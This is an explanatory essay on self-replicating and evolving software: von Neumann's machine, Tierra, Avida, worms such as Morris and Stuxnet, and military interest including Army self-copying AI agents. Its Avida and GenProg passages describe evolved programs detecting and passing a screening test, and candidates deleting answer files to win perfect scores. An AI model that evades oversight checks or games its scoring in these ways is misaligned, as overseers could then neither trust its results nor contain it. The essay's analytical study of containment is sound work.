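# Self-Replicating Artificial Life as a Goal of Military-Funded Research: Feasibility and Containment

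## What would count as self-replicating artificial life

Artificial life is the study of man-made systems that behave in some of the ways living things do. One branch deals with systems that copy themselves, mostly in software, because a program is far easier to copy than a machine. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-reproducing machine in the late 1940s. From about 1990, researchers ran Tierra and Avida, in which self-copying programs mutated and competed inside a simulated computer. Others, with different motives, wrote viruses and worms (a worm is a program that spreads copies of itself between computers over a network). Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, the US Army's plan for self-copying AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take many steps towards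 a goal without step-by-step instruction.

A defence agency that wanted to build software that lives, in some serious sense, outside a laboratory would need a program that makes working copies of itself on computers the agency does not own. The copies would have to vary slightly, the more successful variants would have to become more common, and the population would have to survive while the computers' owners tried to delete it. Worms have copied themselves across networks for decades, and programs have evolved inside simulators for about as long, but it is unclear whether anyone can combine all these abilities in one program. US defence bodies have funded work on several of the parts, including self-organising systems and adaptive software, but no publicly known programme has had the stated aim of building software that both replicates and evolves. Safety researchers would worry about such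 a programme because switching off a single machine would not stop the software. Someone would have to find every copy, and the copies may have changed in the meantime.

### Four abilities

The word "life" runs together four abilities that a program can have separately: copying, heredity, selection and persistence.

Copying is the most common criterion. A replicator is anything that causes other working copies of itself to exist, even if it depends heavily on its surroundings to do so. A computer virus, for instance, uses its host's processor and disk.

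Heredity is the passing of a variant's features to its copies. An ordinary computer worm has almost no heredity, since its copies are meant to be identical and there are no variants whose features could pass on. Accidental errors don't help much. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Thomas Ray, the biologist who created Tierra, calls the machine languages of real computers "brittle". Virtually none of the possible programs in these languages work, so a random change almost always produces a program that does nothing useful. Ray wrote that viruses and worms can replicate "but fortunately, not" evolve, and he thought it unlikely that they ever would.

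Selection is the process by which variants that leave more surviving copies become more common. *Self-Replication, Evolvability and Asynchronicity in Stochastic Worlds* (Nehaniv, 2005) lists the conditions for it. Offspring must resemble their parents but sometimes differ from them in heritable ways. Some of these differences must affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Lifespans and resources must also be finite, so that individuals compete.

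A program can meet these conditions without copying itself. In a genetic algorithm, a standard method for solving engineering problems, the computer keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one against a target the programmer chose, copies the high scorers and adds random changes. This process meets Nehaniv's conditions for evolution, but the candidates are passive data and the surrounding software copies them. Ray objected that such a system can never be as inventive as nature, because the programmer has fixed in advance what counts as success.

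Persistence means continuing to exist in an environment that nobody maintains for the replicator's benefit. The internet is such an environment for worms, because people maintain it for other purposes and delete the worms they find. A digital organism (a self-copying program that mutates and competes inside a simulated computer) instead relies on an experimenter to supply memory and processor time and keep the simulation running. Persistence needs its own entry because Nehaniv's conditions allow this help, so a population could evolve and still disappear when someone stops the simulation.

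These four abilities are the test for every case that follows, from the digital organisms of the 1990s to the Army's agents.

### Where to draw the line

Ray counts a system as living if it is "self-replicating, and capable of open-ended evolution", and he adds that it should evolve structures or processes that its creator did not design or foresee. Open-ended evolution keeps producing new adaptations without reaching a plateau.

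An early experiment shows why Ray set such demanding criteria. *From Idea to Reality*, a history, recounts how Nils Aall Barricelli began with a strip of squares on graph paper, each empty or holding a whole number. At every step, a number copied itself into another square, as many places away as its value. When two numbers landed on the same square, the rules put a different number there, which counted as a mutation. The numbers reproduced, varied and adapted to their surroundings, and then the system reached a stable state. Barricelli complained that however many mutations occurred, the numbers would never become more than numbers. He got further in 1953, working at night on a computer at Princeton that did defence-related work by day. Under new rules, a number could reproduce only with the help of a neighbour, and groups of numbers emerged that reproduced together and sometimes acquired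 parasites.

Ray's definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe a capacity for endless novelty. A run that has produced new adaptations for a billion steps may stop at the next one. Ray reported that his own programs showed open-ended evolution, which would make Tierra alive around 1990. Nehaniv knew Tierra and described it with some admiration, but in 2005 he still listed "build a system that exhibits open-ended evolution" as an unsolved problem and judged that no artificial system had come near the creative power of biological evolution. His assessment implies that no artificial system had yet been confirmed to meet Ray's definition.

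Von Neumann set a lower bar, though for "self-reproduction" rather than life. A growing crystal makes more of itself, but few people would say it reproduces. To exclude such cases, he proposed calling a thing self-reproducing only if it can make another like itself and can also undergo random changes that its offspring inherit. He made this proposal in lectures of 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited and completed as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. The criterion requires copying and heredity but no particular evolutionary outcome. A researcher can test it by changing one element of a system, letting the system reproduce, and checking whether the change appears in the offspring and in their offspring.

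Neither test mentions persistence, and an ordinary worm fails both. This is a serious gap for a defence agency, or for anyone who has to remove a worm, because a worm can fill a network without being remotely alive. Nehaniv's paper then classifies natural and artificial systems by degrees of aliveness, which seems better suited to the question than a single line between living and non-living.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

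Living things reproduce without each generation being simpler than the last. Von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, began with the puzzle of how this is possible. A machine that builds another would seem to need a complete description of it and the equipment to act on that description, which should make the builder more complicated than what it builds.

His solution uses three devices. They sit in a reservoir where simple parts float about in large numbers, and Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, pictures this as an endless lake with switches, girders, cutters and welders drifting on its surface. (The US Navy's Office of Naval Research and the US Army Research Office helped to pay for Burks's report. They were funding an exposition of theory, with no replicator at the end of it.)

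- The constructor, A, takes a description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts.
- The copier, B, takes any description and makes a duplicate of it, much as a machine might duplicate a punched tape.
- The controller, C, makes the other two act in the right order.

Given a description of some machine X, the controller, C, has A build X and then has B copy the description. C inserts the copy into the new X and releases it. For most choices of X, the combined machine of A, B and C is only a very flexible factory. It replicates itself when the description inserted into it is of A, B and C together. It then builds another A, B and C, copies the description, puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. The new machine has everything the original had, so it can do the same again.

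The description is used in two ways. A interprets it as instructions for building, and B copies it without interpreting it. Without the copy, the offspring could still build things but could not reproduce, because it would contain no description of itself. Copying the description without interpreting it also avoids the infinite regress that would arise if the description had to contain a description of itself. Von Neumann stressed that there is no vicious circle, since the description covers only A, B and C, all of which can exist before anyone writes it.

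*Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* gives a practical reason for a machine to copy itself from a description rather than by inspecting itself. To find out what state a part is in, the copier has to prod it, and prodding a live machine may set other parts going, so that the original changes during copying, whereas a description stays fixed. Von Neumann also suspected that direct self-inspection would lead to logical paradoxes. Software mostly avoids the practical problem, because reading a stored program does not change it, even when the program reads itself. The 80-instruction program with which Ray started Tierra has no separate description. It finds its own beginning and end in memory, works out its length, and copies itself instruction by instruction, so the same instructions serve as both machine and description.

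The scheme also shows that heredity resides in the description. Suppose the description covers an extra device, F, which plays no part in reproduction. A random change to the working parts of A, B or C will usually stop the machine from reproducing properly. A change in the description of A, B or C shows up one generation later, usually as sterile offspring. A change in the description of F does not harm reproduction, and the offspring and all their descendants have the modified F. Von Neumann expected most random mutations to be lethal, but the scheme allows for a few that are not.

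Von Neumann worked out only one version in detail, set in a grid of cells that all follow the same simple rules, and he left it for Burks to complete. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a single machine with its tape would take up about 200,000 cells, far more than the computers of the 1950s could handle. Umberto Pesavento produced the first implementation, somewhat simplified, in 1995 and describes it in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. The design shows that it is logically possible for a machine to copy itself and pass on changes, but it doesn't show how such a machine could persist. The machine has an unlimited stock of parts and needs no fuel. *From Idea to Reality* notes that it cannot repair itself and that almost any outside damage would disable it.

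### Copying errors and the reproduction number

Evolution needs copying errors, but too many can end a lineage. If each instruction in an 80-instruction program like Ray's has a 1% chance of being miscopied, the probability of a perfect copy is 0.99 to the power 80, or about 45%. If we ignore useful mutations and count every altered copy as a failure, a program that makes two copies in its lifetime leaves about 0.9 perfect ones on average, and its line eventually dies out. To keep the line going, it must make more than about 2.2 copies on average.

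The chance of a perfect copy falls very quickly as a program gets longer. At the same error rate, an 800-instruction program copies itself perfectly about once in 3,100 attempts.

The chemist Manfred Eigen put the general form of this problem into a model in 1971. Let the program have L instructions, let u be the chance of an error in each, and let the original copy itself s times as fast as its mutants do. Leaving aside the rare errors that undo earlier ones, selection can preserve the original only if

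s × (1 − u)^L > 1

which for small u means that u must stay below roughly ln(s)/L. This limit is the error threshold: the copying error rate above which selection can no longer preserve a replicator's information. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, a paper on the origin of life, gives the usual rule of thumb, that a 1% error rate can sustain a sequence of about 100 units at most. By the same rule a program of a million instructions would need an error rate of about one in a million.

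s compares the original's copying rate with that of its mutants. Mutants that copy themselves almost as fast as the original can crowd it out even while it still leaves more than one perfect copy per lifetime. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* explains that past the threshold, the best replicator disappears and the population drifts among the possible sequences.

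The simple formula is too pessimistic because it treats every change as harmful. *Cooperation and selfishness both occur during molecular evolution* notes that some mutations are effectively neutral, which relaxes the limit. If half of the errors in the 80-instruction program made no difference, about 67% of its copies would work as well as the original, and 1.5 copies per lifetime would be enough. Ray also kept his error rate much lower than 1%. Tierra generally flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 92% and 97% of the copies of an 80-instruction program had no copying errors.

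Computers copy files almost perfectly, so a worm on an ordinary network stays far below the error threshold and has almost no variation for selection to work on. To evolve, it would need another source of variation, and random errors are a poor candidate because they usually break machine code.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of working copies that each copy makes before it is removed. A population grows only if R is above 1.

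R depends on both how accurately a program copies itself and how long it persists. If the 80-instruction program makes three copies in its lifetime at a 1% error rate per instruction, and only perfect copies work, R is about 1.3 and the population grows. If someone starts deleting copies early enough to halve the number each one makes, R falls to about 0.7 and the population shrinks, even though the program copies itself just as accurately as before.

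## Tierra and Avida: programs that evolved inside a simulated computer

In Tierra, the experimenter sets how accurately programs are copied and how quickly they are deleted. Thomas Ray chose an error rate at which most copies were intact, wrote a routine that deletes programs when memory fills up, and left the programs to compete. They changed in ways he had not planned. Avida, which followed in 1993, let researchers choose some of what the programs competed over and record the results in detail.

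Tierra and Avida are good evidence that one program can combine copying, heredity and selection. Neither tested persistence, because each ran its programs in a simulated world that existed only to keep them running.

### How Tierra works

Tierra simulates a computer that nobody has built. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, is a block of the real computer's memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. A run starts with a single self-copying program, the 80-instruction ancestor, which Ray wrote by hand while debugging the simulator and gave no ability except copying. The ancestor copies itself into a free stretch of memory, releases the copy as a separate program and starts again. After about 400,000 executed instructions, the soup holds about 375 programs and is 80% full. Researchers at Google later asked whether replicators could arise from random code, without an ancestor.

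Each program has its own virtual processor, and the simulator runs each processor in turn for a small slice of time. If every program gets the same number of instructions per turn, short programs have the advantage because they finish copying themselves sooner. Ray could also make the slice proportional to the program's length, which removes that advantage, or make it grow faster than length, which favours long programs.

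Once the soup is 80% full, a routine that Ray called the reaper starts deleting programs. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper always deletes the one at the top. Programs move up the queue when they cause errors and down when they successfully execute either of two difficult instructions, so badly damaged programs tend to be deleted early. Sound programs last longer, but their risk of deletion still rises with age. Because the soup stays roughly 80% full, R hovers around 1, and a variant becomes more common only by leaving more copies than its neighbours.

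Variation comes mainly from copying errors. The simulator also flips a bit somewhere in the soup about once every 10,000 instructions, so even a program that never made an error would eventually collect enough mutations to stop working. It also executes instructions slightly unreliably, so an instruction that should add one occasionally adds two or nothing.

On a real processor, almost any of these changes would break a program. Ray altered the usual design in two ways so that some mutants would still work.

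The first was a very small instruction set. Instructions for real processors often contain numbers, such as memory addresses, and Ray counted the same operation with a different number as a different instruction. By that count, a processor with 32-bit instructions has about 4 billion. Tierra has 32, none of which contains a number.

The second was addressing by template. Ordinary code jumps to an exact numbered position, so a jump can land in the wrong place if the code it points to has moved. In Tierra, each jump instruction is followed by a short pattern made of two kinds of do-nothing instruction, written here as 0 and 1. The simulator searches outwards for the nearest complementary pattern, so a jump followed by 0001 goes to the nearest 1110. Ray took the idea from molecules, which interact when their shapes match. Of the ancestor's 80 instructions, 48 are do-nothing instructions used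 in these patterns.

Ray regarded this as his most significant accomplishment. Because it worked on the first attempt, he did not know which of the features were essential. Neither feature is standard on the computers that worms infect.

### Parasites, resistant hosts and shorter replicators

A program in Tierra can write only to its own memory and to the block it has reserved for its offspring. However, it can read and run any other program's code, which made parasites possible.

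The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. A single mutation can turn the first pattern into the second. A program with that mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those, so its offspring lacks a copying routine and cannot reproduce alone. In a crowded soup, though, the offspring's search for the missing pattern usually ends in a neighbour's code, and it uses the neighbour's routine to copy itself. Such parasites still count as replicators. They typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions.

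When parasites became common, hosts became scarce, and many parasites could no longer find a copying routine within search range. Their failed searches counted as errors and moved them up the reaper's queue. As they died, the hosts recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

Some hosts of 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then disappeared. The same parasite survived indefinitely with the ancestor as host. In freely evolving runs, the 79-instruction programs sometimes dominated for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing. Occasionally a parasite of 51 instructions succeeded. Ray tested one that could live alongside the resistant host and found that fourteen other variants of the same length could not invade.

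Another 80-instruction program, which differed from the ancestor in 19 places, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran this program's copying routine, the routine kept control and overwrote the parasite's record of its own position and length. From then on, the parasite's processor copied the other program instead. These programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, drove the parasites to extinction. Later, 61-instruction programs appeared that could reproduce only when a similar program lay beside them in memory, followed by 27-instruction programs that lodged between them and took over their processors.

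The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions, and Ray had not specified any of it. Once parasites existed, a host's success depended on coping with them as well as on copying itself quickly. This supports his argument that self-copying programs can generate criteria for success that no programmer chose.

The programs also became more efficient. When Ray favoured short programs, the shortest to evolve had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps to copy itself, compared with 839 for the ancestor's first copy. In one run of 15 billion instructions, a 36-instruction program evolved a loop that copied three instructions on each pass instead of the ancestor's one. Programmers use the same technique, called unrolling the loop. It saves time because the program checks less often whether it has finished.

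### Where novelty stopped in Tierra

In each run that favoured short programs, the programs eventually stopped getting shorter, however long Ray let the run continue. They stopped at 22 instructions in one run and at 27 or 30 in others. Runs that differed only in their random numbers stopped at different lengths, so the population was getting stuck at whichever good design it happened to reach. Better designs existed, but the population couldn't reach them through small changes that were each useful.

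In runs that favoured long programs, length usually plateaued too, at several hundred instructions. In one run, however, programs grew beyond 23,000 instructions. Ray described this growth as apparently open-ended, though length alone doesn't show that the added code did anything new.

Ray spent longest studying the runs that favoured neither. Program lengths in these runs stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then rose to about 400 to 800 within another million or two. Populations went through quiet and chaotic periods within that range, but Ray never saw one leave it. The longest of these runs lasted 2.86 billion instructions, so a later shift is possible.

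The experimenter also had to find a workable mutation rate, though the range was fairly wide. Ray compared eight rates in runs that favoured short programs. When mutation affected all or half of the programs in each generation, populations often died out, much as the error threshold would suggest. A rate of one in four programs gave the fastest improvement without that risk, and one in eight or sixteen gave the greatest variety of coexisting programs.

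### Avida and the choice of rewards

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. In *Digital Evolution*, a 2003 article about the field, Adami calls Tierra a proof of concept without which his work would not have existed. He wanted a system he could experiment on the way the biologist Richard Lenski experiments on bacteria. The team would leave early versions of Avida running overnight and find in the morning that a bug had sent evolution in a strange direction.

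Avida's main addition was to give organisms extra processor time for performing computing tasks, such as adding two numbers. A researcher chooses the tasks and sets the reward for each. An organism that performs a task runs faster and so copies itself faster. This partly brings back the preset goals that Ray had objected to in genetic algorithms, but Avida's organisms still copy themselves and can also gain by copying more efficiently.

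Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used these rewards to study how evolution produces an ability that needs many parts to work together. Each population began with 3,600 identical organisms of 50 instructions. Copying required only 15 of those instructions, and the other 35 were blanks. Copying replaced about one instruction in 400 with a random one and sometimes inserted or deleted an instruction, so about 80% of the ancestor's offspring were exact copies. The grid had no empty cells, so each new organism replaced its parent or one of the parent's eight neighbours.

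The organisms could read strings of 32 binary digits and earn extra processor time by outputting the correct result of any of nine logic functions. The two easiest functions doubled an organism's speed, and the hardest, EQU ("equals"), multiplied it by 32. To perform EQU, an organism had to compare two strings and output a 1 wherever they agreed and a 0 wherever they differed, with all 32 digits correct. The organisms had only one logic instruction, NAND, and EQU requires at least five coordinated uses of it.

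The researchers then varied which functions earned anything:

| Functions that earned extra processor time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more genomes, about 21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million where every function was rewarded. There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of 50 instructions, and without rewards for simpler functions, selection had no partial successes to preserve. No single simpler function was essential, since at least one population evolved EQU under each of the 36 reward schemes in the middle row.

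Because Avida records every birth, Lenski and colleagues could trace one successful population mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th change along the winning line of descent, in an organism of 60 instructions, 35 of which it needed for EQU. The change just before that destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut the organism's fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever had the resulting genome. When the researchers reversed this harmful mutation in the first EQU organism, EQU disappeared, so the mutation had been a necessary step.

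The paper addresses the objection that its designers rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps. It argues that evolutionary theory requires exactly this, which seems right as a point about biology. This requirement is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to evolve a complicated ability in software on an ordinary network. A program there benefits from whatever helps it copy itself or avoid deletion, and nobody has arranged for each step towards a harder ability to be useful.

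### Ofria's test environment

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of evolving programs that surprised them. One came from Ofria, who had tried to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving faster replication.

He was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted replication rates to stop improving so that he could separate tolerance of mutations from the benefits of performing tasks. He programmed the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure how quickly the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and returned the rest to the population.

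Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, which differed from those the organisms normally received. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test inputs. They passed because the test deleted only mutants that replicated faster than their parents.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Some organisms now performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, depending on the random inputs. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow enough to pass the test. If it passed, it could perform the task later and copy itself faster.

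Mutations produced many responses to the inputs, the test deleted mutants whose responses exposed a faster rate, and the ones it missed multiplied. This process did not require the organisms to know that a test existed. It also makes the percentage of fast mutants caught a poor measure of such a test, because a test that catches 999 of every 1,000 will still fail if the one it misses outgrows the rest of the population. Running the test several times would have made the half-the-time strategy less effective, but it would also have favored organisms that revealed their speed less often.

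Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent while the organisms were running normally, and deleting any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. This left no separate test for the organisms to respond to. His success suggests that screening an evolving population can work, but that a one-off check in a recognisable setting is a weak screen, and a better one may need continuous access to every member of the population and its ancestry. Ofria had that access because he owned the simulator, but somebody trying to remove a replicator from other people's computers would not have it.

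The story is also only an anecdote, so we can't use it to estimate how often a screen would fail in this way. It doesn't include the number of runs or how fast the evasion evolved, and Lehman and colleagues chose it and the others from about 90 submissions because they were surprising.

### The simulated computer as a container

Ray gave three reasons for not evolving programs in the machine code of real computers. The most urgent, he said, was that evolution might produce viruses or worms that were hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. He also wanted a system that would outlast any particular machine. Third, real machine code might be too brittle to evolve much at all, which he admitted could make the other two reasons irrelevant.

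Tierra's simulated computer addresses the danger by running programs written in a language that no real processor can execute. A copy left on an ordinary computer would be as inert as a text file. Tierra's instruction set also has no way to open a file or a network connection. An organism can do little more than move numbers around, search and copy within the soup, and reserve memory there.

This container is only as secure as the simulator, and evolution is good at finding faults in simulators. Lehman and colleagues describe a noughts-and-crosses tournament on an unlimited board in which an evolved player won many games by requesting moves extremely far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. In another case, GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, produced a candidate that deleted the files holding the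 correct answers. With the files gone, the scoring program gave perfect marks to that candidate and all the others.

Unlike Tierra's organisms, GenProg's candidates were real programs that could reach real files. To escape, a Tierran organism would first have to trigger a fault in the simulator, and the most likely result is a crash that destroys the organism along with everything else in the soup. It would also need to produce code that worked on the real processor, in a language it had not evolved to use. That is very unlikely, though the safety comes from the narrow instruction set as much as from the simulation. A designer who gave digital organisms access to files or the internet, perhaps to make them more useful, would remove most of that safety.

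In the mid-1990s, Ray proposed putting digital organisms on the internet while keeping them inside the simulator. Volunteers would run a networked version of Tierra as a low-priority background program, and their machines together would form something like a nature reserve, where organisms could move around in search of idle processor time. He argued, as he had for a single computer, that the organisms could travel only between copies of the simulator and that their code would be mere data anywhere else.

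The network version was intended to produce more complex organisms by giving them a larger and more varied environment. Its ancestor program already had two "cell types", parts of the program that ran at the same time and did different jobs. This division of labour survived long periods of evolution, but the number of cell types did not increase. The safety argument also remained largely untested, because organisms that gain no new abilities pose little challenge to containment.

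### Who paid for the research

Neither Ray's Tierra paper nor the 2003 Avida paper names a defence agency. Ray thanks the Santa Fe Institute, a private research centre, for its support. Lenski and colleagues acknowledge the Biocomplexity Program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, and the foundation of Michigan State University, and say that part of the work took place at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory under a contract with NASA. Ofria and Wilke (2004), who describe the Avida software in *Avida*, credit a single NSF grant. In the annual report on that grant, *BIOCOMPLEXITY*, Lenski (2003) lists Adami and Ofria among the senior staff and gives the subject as experiments with bacteria and computers on the evolution of complexity.

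Defence money did help fund a later Avida paper, *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, which Jeff Clune, Ofria, Lenski and others published in 2008. Its funding statement credits support "in part" from the "Fun Bio" (Fundamental Laws of Biology) program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research. It also lists an NSF grant and the Cambridge Templeton Consortium. The paper examines whether natural selection sets the mutation rate that is best for a population in the long run, and all of its experiments took place inside Avida. DARPA therefore helped pay for research with programs that replicate and evolve, but the researchers used them to study evolution, and nothing in the paper concerns running them outside Avida.

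### Whether either system is open-ended

The DARPA-supported paper found one reason why digital evolution slows down. When the researchers let the mutation rate itself evolve in Avida's standard set-up, it always fell far below the rate that would have produced the most long-term adaptation. Organisms often had to pass through worse designs to reach better ones, as they had for EQU. Most mutations did immediate harm, so organisms with fewer mutations did better in the short term and took over. Their descendants were then even less likely to reach a better design, which strengthened selection for low rates. In a simplified version of Avida, where organisms could improve without first getting worse, the mutation rate evolved to nearly the best level. A replicator that controlled its own mutation rate might therefore reduce its capacity to adapt, although the paper studied only asexual organisms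 in fairly large populations.

Ray and Nehaniv disagreed over whether any artificial system had achieved open-ended evolution, and some of the disagreement is about what the term means. Lehman and colleagues use "open-ended" for evolution that has no specific target and no explicit scoring rule. Tierra meets that definition from the start, whatever evolves later. *avidaR*, a 2023 paper about a tool for searching a database of digital organisms, calls Avida a framework of "open-ended evolution" without claiming to have measured open-endedness. A stricter definition requires evolution to keep producing new adaptations, so someone has to decide what counts as new.

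Counting program lengths overstates the novelty in Tierra, because a program of 612 instructions need not do anything that one of 611 didn't. One run of 526 million instructions produced programs of 366 different lengths, and another of 2.56 billion produced 1,180. By this measure, novelty was still appearing late in the longer run, perhaps at a good rate. However, in Ray's long runs that favoured neither short nor long programs, lengths stayed within the range they had settled into.

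In the 1990s Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues developed a stricter measure called evolutionary activity. It tracks how long the components of a system, such as genotypes, persist and how common they are. They compared the results with those from a copy of the system in which selection was random, to discount components that persisted by luck. Adaptive activity kept growing in the fossil record but not in Evita, a system of self-copying programs similar to Tierra. This counts against open-endedness in Tierra-like systems, but the measure depends on which components researchers track, and no finite run can rule out a later burst of novelty.

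The design of the 2003 Avida experiment imposed part of the limit. The rewards multiplied one another, so an organism that performed all nine functions ran about 34 million (2^25) times as fast, relative to its length, as one that performed none. The experiment rewarded no other logic functions. The line of descent that Lenski and colleagues traced had all nine by the 306th of its 344 changes, and the only improvement left was more efficient copying. The 2008 study raised the limit by rewarding 77 functions, more than any population evolved during a run, but researchers still chose which functions to reward.

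Robert Pennock, a philosopher on the Avida team, took a more relaxed view, telling Discover (2005) that the team could check off more and more of the features that biologists had considered necessary for life. Ray had already moved in a similar direction in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (1995). He kept his two-part definition but preferred to ask whether a system shows a genuine instance of some property peculiar to life, such as evolution, rather than whether the system is alive. Tierra passes that test even though it eventually stopped producing novelty. A replicator could also cause trouble without endless novelty, as Tierra's 51-instruction parasites got past resistant hosts before the system stalled.

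## The Morris worm and Stuxnet: self-copying code on real networks

Programs were copying themselves between real computers almost twenty years before Ray built Tierra. Bob Thomas wrote Creeper in 1971 at Bolt, Beranek and Newman. The company had built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, for the defence research agency ARPA (now DARPA). Guinness World Records' *First computer worm* describes Creeper as an experiment to demonstrate mobile programs. Thomas's version only moved from one machine to the next. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that left copies behind, and a second program, Reaper, to delete them.

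Many worms have followed. Some have done billions of dollars of damage, but nobody has documented one that evolved a new ability on its own.

In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto described worms that did useful jobs on the centre's network, such as reclaiming file space and delivering mail (Spafford, 1994, *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*). They left a small worm running one night and found dozens of crashed machines in the morning. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted on its way between computers, so that the program crashed soon after it loaded. They stopped it with an emergency message they had built in beforehand. If they were right about the cause, a copying error on a real network had produced a broken worm.

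### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet. At the time, the internet connected about 60,000 computers, mostly at research institutions. Within hours the worm had reached most of the major US research centres and some sites on Milnet, the military's unclassified network. It could not reach classified systems, which had no physical connection to the internet.

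According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, Morris wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security with a program that would spread widely, take up little of each computer's capacity and attract no attention. To keep the load down, the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. But Morris worried that system managers would protect their machines by faking a "yes", so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven.

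Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. If other copies contacted an infected computer 70 times in an hour, it would gain about ten extra copies. Each of those would start contacting computers too, so the number of contacts would rise in the next hour. Computers slowed down or stopped working because they were running so many copies. Morris had also expected copies to disappear when people restarted their machines, but people typically did that every week or two and the worm multiplied within hours. When he realised what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late.

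Press reports said that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, a number still widely repeated. *Computer Security* (1989), a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, traces it to an estimate that 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were infected, which somebody then extrapolated to the whole internet. But the worm could infect only certain kinds of computer, and other sites did not have the same proportion of them as MIT. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated that between 1,000 and 3,000 computers were infected.

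The same researcher put the losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The bottom of that range looks too low, since estimates from two government laboratories alone total $172,500, mostly for staff time. The worm did not destroy or alter files, but experts GAO consulted said a slightly different program could have erased them.

University researchers did most of the work to stop the Morris worm. They identified the two software flaws it used by Thursday, posted repairs late that night, and cleared it from most sites by Friday evening. Many sites had disconnected themselves from the network, which protected them but also made it harder to send them the repairs. More than a month later, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied fixes to their customers.

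The official response aimed partly to make future clean-ups less improvised. The National Security Agency's computer security centre held a review on 8 November, and DARPA set up an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. GAO found that nobody was responsible for security across the whole internet and recommended that the president's science adviser set up a group to take responsibility for it. A court convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prosecutors had never used in such a case, and sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

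### The Army's request for computer viruses

Eighteen months after the Morris worm, the US Army invited small companies to investigate computer viruses as weapons. The request is topic A90-217, "Computer Virus Electronic Counter Measure", in the Department of Defense's *Small Business Innovation Research Program* (1990), a catalogue of research that the armed services wanted to fund. Electronic countermeasures jam or deceive an enemy's communications, and the Army wanted to know whether viruses could do the same.

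A company would first analyse whether anyone could introduce a virus remotely into a military communications system, which kinds of virus would suit the purpose and what they would do there. If that went well, it would demonstrate the idea in a second phase. Under the catalogue's usual terms, the first phase would take half a person-year and the second two to five.

Time's *Grapevine* (1990) valued the contract at half a million dollars. It quoted an Army computer-security officer who said many of his colleagues were "quite surprised" to see such research offered to outsiders. Time also claimed, without a source, that the CIA and the National Security Agency were already trying to create viruses as weapons.

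This is good evidence that the Army was interested in viruses as weapons, but weaker evidence that it wanted replicators. The description does not require the "viruses" to copy themselves, and it could cover any hostile program inserted remotely. It does not mention mutation, heredity or evolution. It also includes no work on keeping a virus out of friendly systems, which seems a serious omission so soon after Morris had lost control of his worm.

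### Stuxnet and the limits on its spread

Stuxnet was a worm designed to sabotage the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Sanger's New York Times article *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) reported that it came from Olympic Games, a secret US programme that began under President George W. Bush and was accelerated by President Obama. According to Dawn, the Times said that the programme used code developed with Israel and that its article drew on 18 months of interviews with current and former US, European and Israeli officials. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) quotes a Washington Post report that also attributes the worm to the US and Israel. Neither government has formally acknowledged the operation, so the attribution rests largely on unnamed officials.

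The attackers had a practical reason to use self-copying code. Engineers often program industrial controllers from computers with no network connection, the same kind of isolation that had protected classified systems from the Morris worm. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, a 2011 analysis by the security company Symantec, suggests that the attackers planned for Stuxnet to spread through an organisation until someone carried it to such a computer on a removable drive. They also built in several limits to keep it from spreading indefinitely.

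Stuxnet's sabotage code took effect only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. This check seems to have worked very well, since Stuxnet reached tens of thousands of computers outside Iran and there is no confirmed case of physical damage at any plant other than its target. However, the check restricted only the sabotage, so copies that never found a target could still reproduce.

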